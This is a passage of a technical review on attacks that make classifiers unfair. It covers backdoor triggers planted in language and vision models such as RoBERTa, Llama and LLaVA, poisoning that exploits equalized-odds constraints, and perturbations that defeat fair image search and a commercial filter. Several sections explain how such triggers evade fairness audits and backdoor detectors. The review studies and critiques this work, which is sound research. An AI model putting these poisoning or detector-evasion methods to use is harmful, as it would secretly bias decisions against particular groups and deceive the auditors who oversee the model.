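- ℓ( f(x⊕τ), y ) over other groups' inputs with the trigger

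Here ℓ is the loss on one input. The first average keeps the classifier's behaviour normal without the trigger, the second makes the trigger produce the attacker's label in the target group, and the third keeps the trigger from affecting anyone else.

If training achieves all three aims perfectly and y* is the negative label, the trigger raises the target group's FNR to 1 and lowers its FPR to 0, while other groups' rates stay the same. These two values are swapped if y* is the positive label. Accuracy can hide this damage when one label is rare. If 10% of the comments about a group are toxic, a filter that passes every comment with the trigger is still 90% accurate for that group, although it misses all the toxic ones.

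For a trigger to affect only one group, the model has to infer the group from the input, for example from the topic of a comment. The attacker can then add the same trigger to every input without knowing anyone's group. A trigger that affects every group can also create a gap in error rates between groups, but only if the attacker chooses whose inputs receive it.

### BadFair

Xue, Lou and Zheng (2024), in *BadFair*, planted triggers in text classifiers by altering only the training data. They added a trigger of three tokens (words or parts of words) to 15% of the training texts, about 27,000 comments in the largest dataset. They gave the target group's altered texts the label the attacker wanted and left the labels of the other altered texts unchanged.

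The table shows what share of the texts with the trigger received the attacker's label. The ranges cover the language models RoBERTa, XLNet and Llama-3-8B.

| Task | Target group | Attacker's label | Target group | Other groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting toxic comments | Comments about Jewish topics | Harmless | 91–96% | 20–22% |
| Judging the sentiment of tweets | Women | Negative | 78–84% | 24–27% |
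| Sorting news by topic | Articles about Asia | Sports | 95–96% | 9–14% |

Accuracy on unaltered texts fell by 0.3 to 2.6 percentage points. The news task doesn't involve a protected group, since Xue and colleagues selected the articles using keywords such as "Himalayas" and "Genghis Khan".

The attack needed the correctly labelled texts from other groups to affect only one group. When Xue and colleagues added the trigger only to comments about Jewish topics, RoBERTa labelled 97.6% of those comments harmless, but also 97.4% of the comments about other groups, because it had learned to associate the trigger with harmless comments regardless of group. Adding the trigger to comments about other groups without changing their labels cut the rate for those groups to 24.4%, but the rate for comments about Jewish topics also fell, to 79.5%. Xue and colleagues then used a substitute model to find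 more effective trigger words, which raised the rate for comments about Jewish topics to 91.1% and lowered the rate for other groups to 21.8%.

The attack also worked with fewer altered training texts, but it was less selective. With the trigger in 1% of the training texts, RoBERTa labelled 82.2% of the target group's comments harmless and 42.3% of the others.

### Why a check on ordinary data misses the trigger

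An audit measures a trigger's effect only if its test data contain the trigger. If only some of the test inputs contain it, the measured gap is a weighted average of the gaps with and without the trigger. For example, if the gap is 2 points without the trigger and 70 points with it, a trigger in one of every 10,000 test inputs raises the measured gap by less than 0.01 points.

In the BadFair experiment on toxic comments, the altered model's equal-opportunity gap on unaltered comments was 8.2 points, compared with 7.4 for a model trained on clean data. The parity gap rose more, from 14.3 to 18.5 points. Xue and colleagues don't report the FPR gap, so their check covers only half of equalized odds. The similar equal-opportunity gaps also show only that the altered model was about as unequal as the clean one on that measure, not that either treated the groups equally.

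An ordinary audit could notice the attack in *FABLE* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). The attack adds triggers to harmless training texts associated with one group and relabels those texts as abusive, without adding correctly labelled examples from other groups. For one classifier of sexist tweets, the equal-opportunity gap rose from 11.5 to 19.5 points and accuracy fell from 89.0% to 83.8%. *FABLE* doesn't report separate results for test texts with the trigger. The attack seems closer to poisoning without a trigger.

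Backdoor detectors did little better than a fairness audit at finding BadFair. Xue and colleagues tried PICCOLO and DBS, which search for words that push clean examples from one class into another. Given 50 clean models and 50 with an ordinary trigger, each detector found at least 45 of the altered models. With BadFair triggers, PICCOLO found 6 of the 50 and DBS found 9. The clean examples in a class come from several groups, and the trigger works on only one of them. A version of PICCOLO that searched each group separately classified 14 of 20 models correctly, but random guessing would do at least that well about 6% of the time.

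Some triggers may be impossible to find by testing. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a malicious company training a classifier for a client can add a backdoor that no efficient test can find by submitting inputs, unless the tester has a secret key. In their example, a bank outsources its loan classifier, and the company sells applicants a tiny change to the requested amount that guarantees approval. The trigger would work for anyone, but the company could create a gap between groups by selling it to only one. The proof doesn't apply to BadFair, and Goldwasser and colleagues think attacks based on altered training data are probably detectable in principle.

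### Content about a group and decisions about its members

In BadFair's main example, a false negative lets a toxic comment about Jewish topics through a filter. The comment harms the people it attacks, but the filter's decision is about the comment's author, who may belong to any group and gets to keep the comment online. A filter could therefore have equal error rates across groups of authors and still let through far more abuse of one group than of others.

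*TrojFair* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2023) used the same training method on images. In one experiment, the trigger made a classifier label skin conditions as malignant if the patient had dark skin. Such a classifier diagnoses members of the group themselves, so a false positive could lead to needless worry and treatment for them.

Neither paper reports error rates with the trigger. Xue and colleagues' formula for attack success counts every comment about the target group, including harmless comments that the filter should pass. But the FNR gap can be worked out from their other figures. Let π be the toxic share of a group's comments, H the share that the model labels harmless, and A its accuracy. Then

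2π × FNR = π + H − A

With the trigger, RoBERTa labelled 69.3 percentage points more of the target group's comments harmless than of the others, and its accuracy differed by 45.5 points between the two. If the target group had the lower accuracy, as the attack intends, and the toxic share was the same in both groups, then

FNR gap = (0.693 + 0.455) / 2π = 0.574 / π

The gap was therefore more than 57 points whatever share of the comments was toxic, and 82 points if that share was 70%. The model labelled just 22% of the comments about other groups harmless, so Xue and colleagues may have counted only toxic comments. In that case, their success rates are the FNRs, and the gap is 69 points.

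In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, a standard image network labelled 93.6% of dark-skinned patients' images as malignant when they contained the trigger, compared with 12.4% of light-skinned patients' images. If 20% of each group's images showed malignant conditions, the false positive rate was at least 92% for dark-skinned patients and at most 15.5% for light-skinned patients.

Yavuz and Gursoy (2024), in *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks*, measured a false negative rate directly, but for only one group. They added a sentence praising a male actor to some film reviews in the training data and labelled those reviews negative. With 3% of the training reviews altered, three neural networks misclassified every positive test review that contained the sentence. The experiment did not include a matching test with "she" in place of "he", so the networks may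 misclassify positive reviews that praise women just as often.

### Anchoring Bias and further training

Developers often download a public model and continue training it on their own data, which tends to weaken a planted trigger. Luo and Shu designed a trigger to survive this. They add terms to the training loss that act on the model's internal representations, the numbers it computes before giving an answer. When the trigger appears, these terms push the target group's representations into a tight cluster far from their usual position and keep other groups' representations nearly unchanged. The method also simulates later training on substitute tasks and readjusts the trigger after each round.

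The trigger combines a phrase in the question with a change of up to 48/255 to each pixel, six times the usual limit for images. Luo and Shu measure disparity as the difference in accuracy between the target group and everyone else. The table gives results for LLaVA, a model with 7 billion parameters, on photographs of skin conditions. The attack's goal was to make the model answer "melanoma" for women. The last two rows show the earlier attacks, which Luo and Shu adapted to the same model.

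| | At release | After one round of further training | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's accuracy with the trigger | 11.3% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| Men's accuracy with the trigger | 60.5% | 90.7% | 93.2% |
| Gap with the trigger | 49.2 points | 30.0 points | 30.9 points |
| Gap without the trigger | 8.4 points | 0.7 points | 0.6 points |
| Gap with BadFair's trigger | 55.7 points | 9.5 points | 6.4 points |
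| Gap with TrojFair's trigger | 64.3 points | 16.2 points | 8.8 points |

Further training undid much of the harm to women, but the effect persisted. Two other training methods left gaps of 27.6 and 33.0 points after two rounds. At release, the trigger also lowered accuracy for men by 15 points.

Accuracy on ordinary images differed by 8.4 points between the groups, which a fairness check at release could have detected. Luo and Shu don't report the corresponding gap for a model without the trigger, so it isn't clear how much of the difference the attack caused. After two rounds, the gap on ordinary images was under 1 point, although similar accuracy doesn't guarantee equalized odds.

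The accuracy gap gives only a rough idea of the error rates under the trigger. If 10% of each sex's images showed melanoma and all the women's errors after two rounds were false diagnoses of melanoma, women's FPR would be about 42% and men's at most 7.5%.

Results for other models and data varied widely. On chest X-rays, where the target group was men, LLaVA's gap with the trigger shrank from 22.7 to about 14 points, but the model answered only 35% of ordinary questions correctly at release. For DeepSeek-VL, a smaller model tested on the skin photographs, the gap with the trigger grew from 12 to about 70 points. At release, its gap on ordinary images was 13.8 points, larger than the 12-point gap with the trigger.

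Two details weaken the evidence that the trigger persists. Luo and Shu assume that the attacker can't alter the later training data, but they also write that they poisoned 10% of the data "at each stage". If that includes the later rounds, new poisoned data reinforced the trigger after the model's release. The test sets also seem small. Most of the accuracy figures for women after the second round are multiples of 1/77, which suggests 77 images, so one changed prediction would move the accuracy by 1.3 percentage points.

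### What the attacker needs

All these attacks require access before the model is deployed. For BadFair, the attacker must alter part of a dataset that the developer will use, and must know the group and true label of the altered texts. For Anchoring Bias, the attacker must control all of the initial training. An attacker who only changes inputs at test time needs neither kind of access, and Cerreta and Costa manipulated a production classifier without access to its training data or parameters.

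An attacker with a working trigger doesn't need gradients, group membership or true labels at test time, but someone still has to put the trigger into the inputs. People who write toxic comments can add the words themselves. A patient has no reason to add a pattern that produces a false diagnosis, so an attacker in a clinic would probably need access to the imaging software.

The experiments measured success when every relevant test input contained the trigger, and didn't estimate how many inputs an attacker could reach in practice. The most effective triggers may also be easy to notice. When Xue and colleagues used a particular sentence structure as the trigger instead of inserted words, the accuracy gap fell from 45.5 to 20.8 points.

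A more natural trigger could activate by accident. *FIDA* (2026) tested facial features such as glasses and lip colour as triggers and found that success rates differed between racial groups. It did not measure how often people who naturally have these features set off the trigger. If a feature were more common in one group, that group could suffer more errors even when nobody used the trigger deliberately.

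*Your RAG is Unfair* (Bagwe, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2025) extends fairness triggers to language models that retrieve documents before writing an answer. The resulting harm is biased text, which FNR and FPR don't measure directly.

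## Proofs and experiments on corrupted training data

When a lender trains a classifier to satisfy equalized odds, training makes the groups' error rates match on the training data, so an attacker who corrupts the records of a small group can change how the lender treats a large one. The attacker needs no trigger, and later applicants submit unaltered applications. The attack can lower accuracy for everyone, open a gap in error rates between groups of real applicants while the rates stay equal on the training data, or do both.

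### How equalized odds spreads errors to the large group

*On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise* (Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2023) proves that a tiny amount of poisoning can ruin a classifier that must satisfy equalized odds. The attacker knows the learning algorithm and the true data distribution, and controls a share α of the training records.

Suppose a lender has 10,000 genuine training records, 9,900 from group A and 100 from group B, and half of each group is qualified. The attacker adds 100 records, just under 1% of the new total. Each is a copy of a group B record with the label reversed.

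Everyone in B now appears twice, once as qualified and once as unqualified. The two copies have identical features, so the classifier has to treat them alike. If it accepts a share p of B's records, it accepts the same share of those labelled qualified and of those labelled unqualified:

TPR(B) = FPR(B) = p

Equalized odds then requires TPR(A) = FPR(A) = p. Since half of group A is qualified,

error rate in A = ½ · (1 − p) + ½ · p = ½

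If p is 0.6, for example, the lender wrongly rejects 1,980 of A's 4,950 qualified applicants and wrongly accepts 2,970 of its 4,950 unqualified ones. Changing p reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. Deciding partly at random doesn't help, because the classifier still accepts both copies with the same probability.

If the lender did not require equal error rates, it could classify group A as well as before and would at worst misjudge the 100 people in B, who are 1% of applicants. None of the planted records concerns A, so they harm A only through this requirement.

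Loosening the constraint barely lowers A's error rate. If the lender tolerates a gap of up to δ in each rate, A's error rate is still at least ½ − δ, or 45% for a tolerance of 5 percentage points. A larger group B can lower it more. If B had 200 people and the attacker could still copy only 100 of them, TPR(B) could exceed FPR(B) by at most one third, and A's error rate would be at least 33%. The 50% figure also depends on A's base rate. If only 10% of A were qualified, the lender could reject everybody and be wrong about 10% of A, but it would make no loans.

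A simple script could find pairs of identical records with opposite labels. But finding them doesn't reveal which record in each pair is genuine, and deleting both would leave the lender with no data on B.

The constraint also fails to protect B. A classifier that judges every real member of B correctly accepts half of them, so it passes the check on the corrupted data with p = ½. A classifier that accepts half of B at random also passes. If the lender used the accurate classifier for B, the TPR would be 1 in B and 0.5 in A, and the FPR would be 0 in B and 0.5 in A. Both gaps would be 50 points among real applicants, even though they would be zero in the training data.

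### Other criteria under the same attacker

Blum and colleagues find that the loss of accuracy depends heavily on which criterion the learner has to satisfy.

| Criterion | Accuracy loss that the attacker can force |
|---|---|
| None | proportional to α |
| Demographic parity | proportional to α |
| Calibration: in each group, 70% of people with a score of 0.7 are positive, and so on | at most proportional to α |
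| Equal opportunity | proportional to √α |
| Predictive parity: accepted people are equally likely to be qualified in each group | a constant, however small α is |
| Equalized odds | a constant, however small α is |

The constant losses occur when the smaller group's share of the population is no larger than about α. The results for demographic parity and equal opportunity rely on randomized classifiers, which sometimes replace the ordinary decision with a random acceptance or rejection, using different probabilities for each group. Blum and colleagues also assume that some available classifier satisfies the fairness criterion on clean data.

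The copying attack does little harm under equal opportunity. The lender can accept everyone in B, which gives B a TPR of 1, and continue to classify A well. This results in 50 wrongful approvals among 10,000 applicants. Equalized odds rules out this strategy because accepting everyone also raises B's FPR to 1.

An attacker can do more damage under equal opportunity when B is somewhat larger. Suppose B is 10% of the population, half of each group is qualified, and the attacker controls 1% of the records. The attacker adds records with the features of B's unqualified applicants and labels them qualified. These make up about 17% of the B records labeled qualified, so a perfect classifier appears to have a TPR of only 0.83 in B. The lender can equalize the TPRs by rejecting 17% of A's qualified applicants, which adds errors on 7.6% of all applicants, or by accepting all of B's unqualified applicants,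 which adds errors on 5%. Corrupting 1% of the data therefore lowers accuracy by at least 5 percentage points.

The loss can't grow much faster than √α. If B's share of the population is below √α, changing every decision in B affects less than a √α fraction of people. If B is larger, the attacker has too few records to move B's TPR by more than a constant multiple of √α.

### Equal rates on paper

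The learner can check fairness only on the corrupted data, so a classifier that loses little accuracy can still be unfair to real applicants. The lender in the earlier example, with 9,900 people in A and 100 in B, wants demographic parity. Its original classifier is perfect and accepts half of each group. This time the attacker adds 100 records to B that the classifier would accept, so B's acceptance rate appears to be 75%. The randomized classifier in Blum and colleagues' proof restores parity by rejecting a third of B's accepted applicants at random.

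Overall accuracy falls by only 0.17 percentage points, but the lender now accepts every qualified person in A and about 33 of the 50 qualified people in B, a TPR gap of 33 points.

Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *On the Impossibility of Fairness-Aware Learning from Corrupted Data*, measure unfairness on the true distribution. In their model, each training record falls under the attacker's control with probability α, and the attacker can replace those records with anything but can't choose which ones they are. Let ρ be the share of the whole population that is both positive and in the group where positive cases are rarer. They construct a set of classifiers for which every learning algorithm fails on some distribution. With probability at least one half, the algorithm picks a classifier whose TPR gap exceeds that of a better available one by at least

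α / [ 2(1 − α) · ρ ]

The increase can't exceed 100 points, and a further limit applies when negative cases are very rare. A companion theorem covers attacks that leave the chosen classifier with the highest accuracy available. If ρ′ is the share of cases that are positive and in the other group, the guaranteed increase shrinks by a factor of 1 − ρ/ρ′. The table shows the results of both theorems for α = 1% and ρ′ = 40%.

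| ρ | Increase in the TPR gap | Increase with no loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 points | 9 points |
| 2% | 25 points | 24 points |
| 1% | 51 points | 49 points |
| 0.5% | 100 points | 99 points |

The proofs construct two populations that need different classifiers, then show how an attacker can make their training data look the same. Any classifier the learner chooses is wrong for one of the populations, and collecting more data from the same source doesn't help.

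These results are worst cases, and many real datasets may be less fragile than the ones Konstantinov and Lampert construct. They also have to exclude classifiers that accept everyone, since those always satisfy both equal opportunity and demographic parity. The gap between groups can become extreme, but the accuracy loss that these theorems guarantee is at most α/(1 − α), or about 1% here. Blum and colleagues nevertheless describe the earlier result as a constant loss of accuracy.

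### The fewest records an attacker has to change

Jo, Sohn and Lee (2022), in *Breaking Fair Binary Classification with Optimal Flipping Attacks*, calculate how much corruption is enough to cancel an equal-opportunity constraint. Their attacker chooses which records to alter and can change their labels and group membership, but not other features. The classifier doesn't use group membership as an input. The learner picks the most accurate classifier that has equal TPRs on the training data, and the attacker wants it to pick the one it would have chosen without the constraint.

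With n(A) and n(B) for the numbers of qualified people in each group, their formula amounts to

records to change = TPR gap × n(A) · n(B) / { [ n(A) + n(B) ] × max(TPR, FNR) }

where the TPR and FNR in the last term are for both groups together. Take a lender with 400 training records whose most accurate classifier accepts 85 of 100 qualified people in A and 35 of 50 in B. The gap is 15 points and the overall TPR is 0.80, so the formula gives 6.25 records.

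The attacker takes six of B's wrongly rejected applicants and changes their recorded group to A. The TPR is now 85/106 in A and 35/44 in B, which both round to 0.80. This changes 1.5% of the records, but no labels or features that the classifier uses. The classifier is still the most accurate one and now seems almost perfectly fair, so a lender that allows for rounding will choose it, even though the TPR gap among real applicants is still 15 points.

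The formula is exact when the attacker's target is the only classifier with the highest accuracy. For other targets, Jo and colleagues give lower and upper limits that can be far apart. Like the impossibility result, the formula implies that an attacker needs to corrupt little data when one group has few positive cases.

They tested the attack on 6,000 artificial records with two features, in which group and label were correlated. The attacker changed the group field in 3.2% of the training records. The table gives averages over five runs. The unfairness figure is the difference between the overall true positive rate (TPR) and the TPR of the group furthest from it, so the gap between the two groups' TPRs is one to two times that figure.

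| Training method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Unfairness before | Unfairness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness constraints | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Err-Tol, designed to tolerate corrupted records | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| FR-Train, which uses a clean validation set | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

Accuracy rose in all three cases because the attack partly or wholly removed the effect of a constraint that had been lowering it. A developer who checked only accuracy would think the new data had improved the model. After the attack, Err-Tol had an accuracy of 0.88 and an unfairness of 0.19, the same as ordinary logistic regression without a constraint. Changing the group field at random was enough to raise Err-Tol's unfairness to 0.18.

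### Attacks on classifiers trained for equalized odds

Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, attacked logistic regression models trained under an equalized-odds constraint. They compared Black and white defendants in COMPAS, and men and women in Adult. They report the same patterns for both datasets. The COMPAS results below are averages over 100 runs.

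Their attacker wants to reduce accuracy for everyone, and a wider fairness gap is a by-product. The attacker adds records from a separate pool, keeping their original labels in adversarial sampling, but may reverse them in adversarial labelling. At each step, the attack adds the record with the highest weighted sum of the model's loss on that record and the fairness gap that many copies of it would create.

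When the added records equalled 20% of the clean data, the constrained models were about as accurate as a model that gives everybody the most common label. Unconstrained models lost noticeably less accuracy, and constrained models lost more when the limit on the gap was tighter.

The most effective attack put most of its records in the smallest group, Black defendants with the positive label. The unconstrained models misclassified almost all of the added records and were otherwise little affected. A model with a permitted gap of 1 point had to classify more of them correctly, about 20% when they equalled 10% of the clean data and almost 40% when they equalled 20%, and its accuracy on the genuine records fell. The attack hurt white defendants, the majority, more than Black defendants in the constrained models, but hurt Black defendants more in the unconstrained ones.

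The gap between groups also widened on clean test data. The table shows the larger of the TPR and FPR gaps, in percentage points, when the added records equalled 10% of the clean data. The attacks on the unconstrained model targeted only accuracy, because that model has no constraint to exploit.

| | No constraint | Permitted gap of 10 points | Permitted gap of 1 point | Exact equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
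| No attack | 21 | 11 | 6 | 7 |
| Randomly chosen extra records | 19 | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Adversarial sampling | 26 | 29 | 37 | 53 |
| Adversarial labelling | 28 | 28 | 39 | 55 |

Before the attack, all three constrained models were fairer than the unconstrained one. Under adversarial sampling, all three were less fair, and the model with the strictest constraint was the least fair. Also letting the attacker reverse labels had little further effect.

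An invented example shows how an attack can reduce both accuracy and fairness. Suppose a training set has 100 qualified people in group B, and the attacker adds 50 more whom the classifier can't recognise as qualified. Even if the lender accepts all of the original 100, B's TPR in the training data is 0.67. To satisfy the constraint, the lender has to lower A's TPR to 0.67. Among ordinary applicants, who don't resemble the 50 added ones, the TPR is then 1 in B and 0.67 in A. The constraint has made the lender reject a third of A's qualified applicants and has created a 33-point gap in B's favour.

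The way the data was split probably makes the attacks look stronger than they would on the original datasets. Models trained on COMPAS and Adult are barely more accurate than a constant guess, so Chang and colleagues moved the hardest cases from the clean training and test data into the attacker's pool. Adversarial sampling could therefore add correctly labelled records of a kind that the rest of the data lacked.

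### Altered training images with correct labels

An attacker can also bias a model that has no fairness constraint. Zeng, Yue and colleagues, in *On Adversarial Robustness of Demographic Fairness in Face Attribute Recognition*, made small changes to training photographs and left every label correct. They did not alter the test photographs, though later papers sometimes cite this work as a test-time attack.

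The attacker picks a group to harm, such as smiling men, and a reference group. The attacker then uses PGD to change photographs of the first group so that the network's internal features for them resemble those of the reference group. A second term in the objective keeps the network's prediction of "smiling" close to the true label. One version of the attack moves the group's features as a whole, and the other matches individual photographs using an added gender classifier. When the developer retrains the last part of the network on the changed photographs, the decision boundary shifts towards the targeted group, and the network misclassifies more of that group's unaltered photographs. The attacker needs full knowledge of the network but no access to the test data.

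Zeng and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training data and compared men with women. The table gives their results for ResNet-18, a standard image network. The equalized-odds figure seems to be the sum of the TPR and FPR gaps, since it can exceed 1.

| Task | Gap before | Gap, whole-group version | Gap, individual version | Balanced accuracy before | Balanced accuracy, whole-group version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
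| Attractiveness, CelebA | 0.03 | 1.05 | 0.54 | 76.1% | 64.8% |
| Smiling, CelebA | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 92.0% | 89.5% |
| Age, CelebA | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 80.0% | 69.4% |
| Age, FairFace | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 75.0% | 72.5% |

Smiling was the easiest attribute to predict and the hardest to attack. Chang and colleagues' attacks and simpler baselines, run on the same tasks and three networks, never raised the sum above 0.20. The comparison is imperfect because Chang and colleagues' attacks exploit a fairness constraint, and these networks were trained on balanced data without one.

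The paper has some errors in its figures. For one network, LightCNN-9, the text gives a sum of 0.33 on attractiveness after the whole-group attack, while the table of results gives 1.02. The table is more likely to be right, because it lists a parity gap of 0.51, and with balanced data the sum should be about twice that. But two sets of three figures each appear twice in the table, for different tasks, which suggests copying mistakes. None of the repeated figures are among the ResNet-18 results above. Zeng and colleagues also propose a defence, which narrowed the gaps but didn't return them to their original size.

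### Older and newer attacks compared

*Exacerbating algorithmic bias through fairness attacks* (Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues, 2021), an early paper on poisoning aimed at fairness, introduced two attacks. The "anchoring" attack places poisoned records near chosen targets to shift the decision boundary, and the "influence" attack strengthens the link between group and decision.

In *Adversarial Bias*, Chan and Tong (2025) compare anchoring with a new method that tries to make a classifier accept everyone in the advantaged group and reject everyone else. The method trains a substitute model, finds people whose predictions don't fit that pattern, and adds copies of them to the training data with the label that fits. It then retrains the substitute and repeats the process. They prove that adding enough suitably constructed records produces this result, with TPR and FPR gaps of 100 percentage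 points, for naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats features as independent once the label is known.

They tested four types of model on German Credit, COMPAS and a dataset on drug use, comparing men and women. The table gives changes in percentage points for two types of model. The gap is the larger of the TPR and FPR gaps. The anchoring results are for a version that chooses its targets at random and keeps the least fair of 100 candidate datasets.

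| | New attack: gap | New attack: accuracy | Anchoring: gap | Anchoring: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, logistic regression | +82.8 | −23.5 | +37.0 | −6.5 |
| German Credit, decision tree | +76.5 | −21.5 | +21.4 | −10.0 |
| Drug use, logistic regression | +83.4 | −24.4 | +43.9 | −14.5 |
| Drug use, decision tree | +72.9 | −20.5 | +11.3 | −13.2 |
| COMPAS, logistic regression | +77.0 | −28.1 | +66.5 | −13.4 |
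| COMPAS, decision tree | +77.5 | −30.6 | −3.6 | −1.7 |

The new attack widened the gap more in every case, and its advantage was largest on decision trees. But these results come from adding one poisoned record for every clean one, and few real attackers could supply half of the training data.

At this budget, the attack cut accuracy by 18 to 42 points in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. A developer would probably notice such a drop, although Chan and Tong describe the attack as stealthy and say that it maintains overall performance. In the twelfth, a nearest-neighbour model on COMPAS, accuracy fell by 4.4 points and the gap grew by 15.9. Chan and Tong did not test fairness-trained models or targets that differ from the attacker's substitute, and they leave both to future work.

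## Evidence from systems in use

Most of the attacks described so far ran on public datasets and on models that researchers had trained themselves. Two studies come closer to practice, though neither targeted a live service. One attacked a search engine that used a company's fairness algorithm, and the other manipulated a commercial image filter.

### An attack on image search

In *Subverting Fair Image Search with Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, Ghosh, Jagielski and Wilson (2022) built an image search engine designed to show a demographically balanced set of people. One model found photographs that matched a text query and scored their relevance. FMMR, an algorithm that the e-commerce company Shopify developed and used, then reordered them. It compares numerical summaries of the images and favors pictures that differ from those above them in the list, so it doesn't need labels for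 anyone's race or sex.

The database had 8,692 photographs, each showing one person. Light-skinned men appeared in 60% of them and dark-skinned women in 2.6%. Three test queries, including "tennis player", each returned between 75 and 131 photographs.

In Ghosh and colleagues' study, the attacker runs an image site whose pictures the search engine collects. The attacker can't alter the search engine's training data and doesn't know which models or fairness algorithm it uses. The researchers trained a separate network to alter photographs so that two public face-analysis models misjudged the person's group. No colour value in a pixel could change by more than 10 out of 255, slightly above the limit of 8 common in image research. The altered photographs also misled FMMR, which they had not used to train the network.

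The attacker altered between 20% and 100% of the photographs that matched a query. For the query with the fewest results, 20% was only 15 photographs. Ghosh and colleagues measured the harm as the percentage change in average attention for light-skinned men minus the percentage change for the group that did worst. This difference was about 30 percentage points when 20% of the photographs were altered, and over 50 points for some list lengths when all of them were. The measure of search quality never changed by more than 0.7%, so an operator who monitored only relevance would have seen almost no change.

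Disguising dark-skinned men as light-skinned helped light-skinned men about as much as disguising light-skinned men as dark-skinned. Ghosh and colleagues explain this with a ranked list of 8 light-skinned people and 4 dark-skinned people, with the dark-skinned people all near the bottom. A proportional top six would include 2 dark-skinned people. If 2 of the 4 are mislabelled as light-skinned, the algorithm counts only 2 dark-skinned people in 12 and moves only one up. If 4 of the light-skinned people are mislabelled as dark-skinned instead, they take the places meant for dark-skinned people because they are more relevant to the query. No version of the attack favoured a minority group.

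The attack had no effect on a second algorithm, which LinkedIn uses to search for job candidates. That algorithm needs a group label for each person, and the labels guessed from photographs were so inaccurate that its rankings were unfair even before the attack. The effect on FMMR also varied between queries, and real search engines have far larger databases than the one tested.

### Why exposure is not an error rate

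In this study, the first result gets 36% of the attention, the second 23% and the tenth less than 1%. Unlike a lender, which can approve every qualified applicant, a search engine can put only one result first. The study's measures compare each group's share of the top results with its share of all the results, and compare the average attention each group receives. They don't use a true label, so they are closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds.

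The attack shows that altered inputs can defeat a fairness algorithm, but it doesn't show how much they would change a classifier's FNR or FPR. Someone could treat the ranking as a classifier by counting relevant photographs as positive cases and places in the top ten as positive decisions, but if all 131 photographs for "tennis player" were relevant, even the best ranking would have 121 false negatives.

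The attack also harms people whose photographs nobody altered, because photographs compete for places and moving one up pushes another down. By contrast, an attack on an ordinary classifier's inputs affects only the altered cases, which Ghosh and colleagues think may make such attacks difficult to exploit in practice.

### A production image filter

Cerreta and Costa used a commercial filter for sexually explicit images to sort faces by group. They put the same overlay on every photograph and treated the filter's output as a guess about the person's group. The best single overlay distinguished Black from white faces with 86% accuracy. The figure was 66% for distinguishing men from women and 65% for distinguishing people aged up to 25 from older people. Random guessing would be 50% accurate.

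In Cerreta and Costa's best run on race, the filter flagged 211 of 250 altered photographs of white people and 31 of 250 altered photographs of Black people. If the original portraits were harmless, as photographs in this face dataset generally are, the false-positive rates were about 84% and 12%, a gap of 72 percentage points. Cerreta and Costa don't report how often the filter flagged the same faces without the overlay.

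This gap exists only among photographs with the overlay. The overlay doesn't change the filter, so the experiment doesn't show any change in error rates for other users. To harm those users, an attacker would have to alter their photographs, for example through an app that processes pictures before upload. The overlay changes the colour and brightness of whole regions of the picture, so people might notice it.

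Finding an overlay took about five hours on the researchers' own computer and could require up to 26 million queries, which would take a month on an online service at ten queries a second. It is also doubtful that queries alone are enough, because the search concentrates on the parts of an image that most affect the filter's output, and the method Cerreta and Costa cite for finding those parts uses the model's gradients. An outsider would have to identify those parts some other way, perhaps with a substitute model.

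In all 12 of Cerreta and Costa's runs on race, the filter flagged white faces more often than Black ones. They suggest that the filter's training data may be biased. However, their scoring formula seems to reward overlays for producing this pattern, which may be why the runs agree.

### Who could gain from a wider gap

A rival company or a critic who wants to discredit a classifier needs to change only a few inputs if those inputs are in the audit sample. If an audit covers 500 qualified applicants from one group, turning 25 approvals into denials lowers that group's measured TPR by 5 percentage points, however many customers the lender has.

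Someone can profit from biased decisions even without a measurable gap between groups. Each time one lender rejects a creditworthy applicant, another lender gains a possible customer.

Intermediaries such as loan brokers, recruitment agencies and suppliers of hospital software have the best access, because they handle many people's inputs before those inputs reach a classifier and often know each person's sex, age or race. True labels are harder to get, but an attacker doesn't need them when the same group has the higher acceptance rate among both qualified and unqualified people.

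The cases in the table are plausible but invented.

| Use | Who might gain | What they would have to control | An obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | A rival lender that wants the good applicants whom the first lender rejects | Applications that pass through a broker or data supplier | The lender can check income and debts against other records |
| Hiring | A software company that wants to discredit a competitor | CVs that an agency or job site converts before screening | Rejected candidates' true labels are unknown, so the error gap is hard to prove |
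| Recidivism scores | An official who wants harsher treatment of one group | Criminal records or answers to a questionnaire | Defendants can challenge false entries |
| Medical diagnosis | A clinic that earns money from unnecessary treatment | The software that processes scans | A doctor or a further test may contradict the diagnosis |
| Content moderation | People who want abuse of a particular group to stay online | Their own posts | Other users can report the posts |

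Attacks on content moderation require the least access, because people who post abuse write the inputs themselves and know which posts are abusive. Suppose a filter catches 80% of abusive posts about a group, and an organised campaign writes 40% of those posts. If rewording gets half of the campaign's otherwise blocked posts through, the filter's FNR for abuse of that group rises from 20% to 36%. The rewording is a fairness attack if its purpose is to leave that group less protected than others. If the campaign only wants to evade the filter, the wider gap in FNR between groups is a side effect.

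In the other four uses, the people being classified usually have little reason to help, so the attacker has to alter their inputs without their knowledge.

### Can one person change a group's error rate?

A person who alters only their own application can reverse only one decision. That moves the group's true positive rate (TPR) by 2 percentage points if the group has 50 qualified people, but by only 0.005 points if it has 20,000. Lowering the larger group's TPR by 5 points requires reversing 1,000 decisions.

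The attacker would have to alter more than 1,000 applications, because some decisions can't be reversed within the budget. In the earlier example of a linear classifier, altering all of group B's applications lowered its TPR by 30 points, so altering a random one in six would lower it by about 5. In a group with 20,000 qualified people, that is about 3,300 of their applications.

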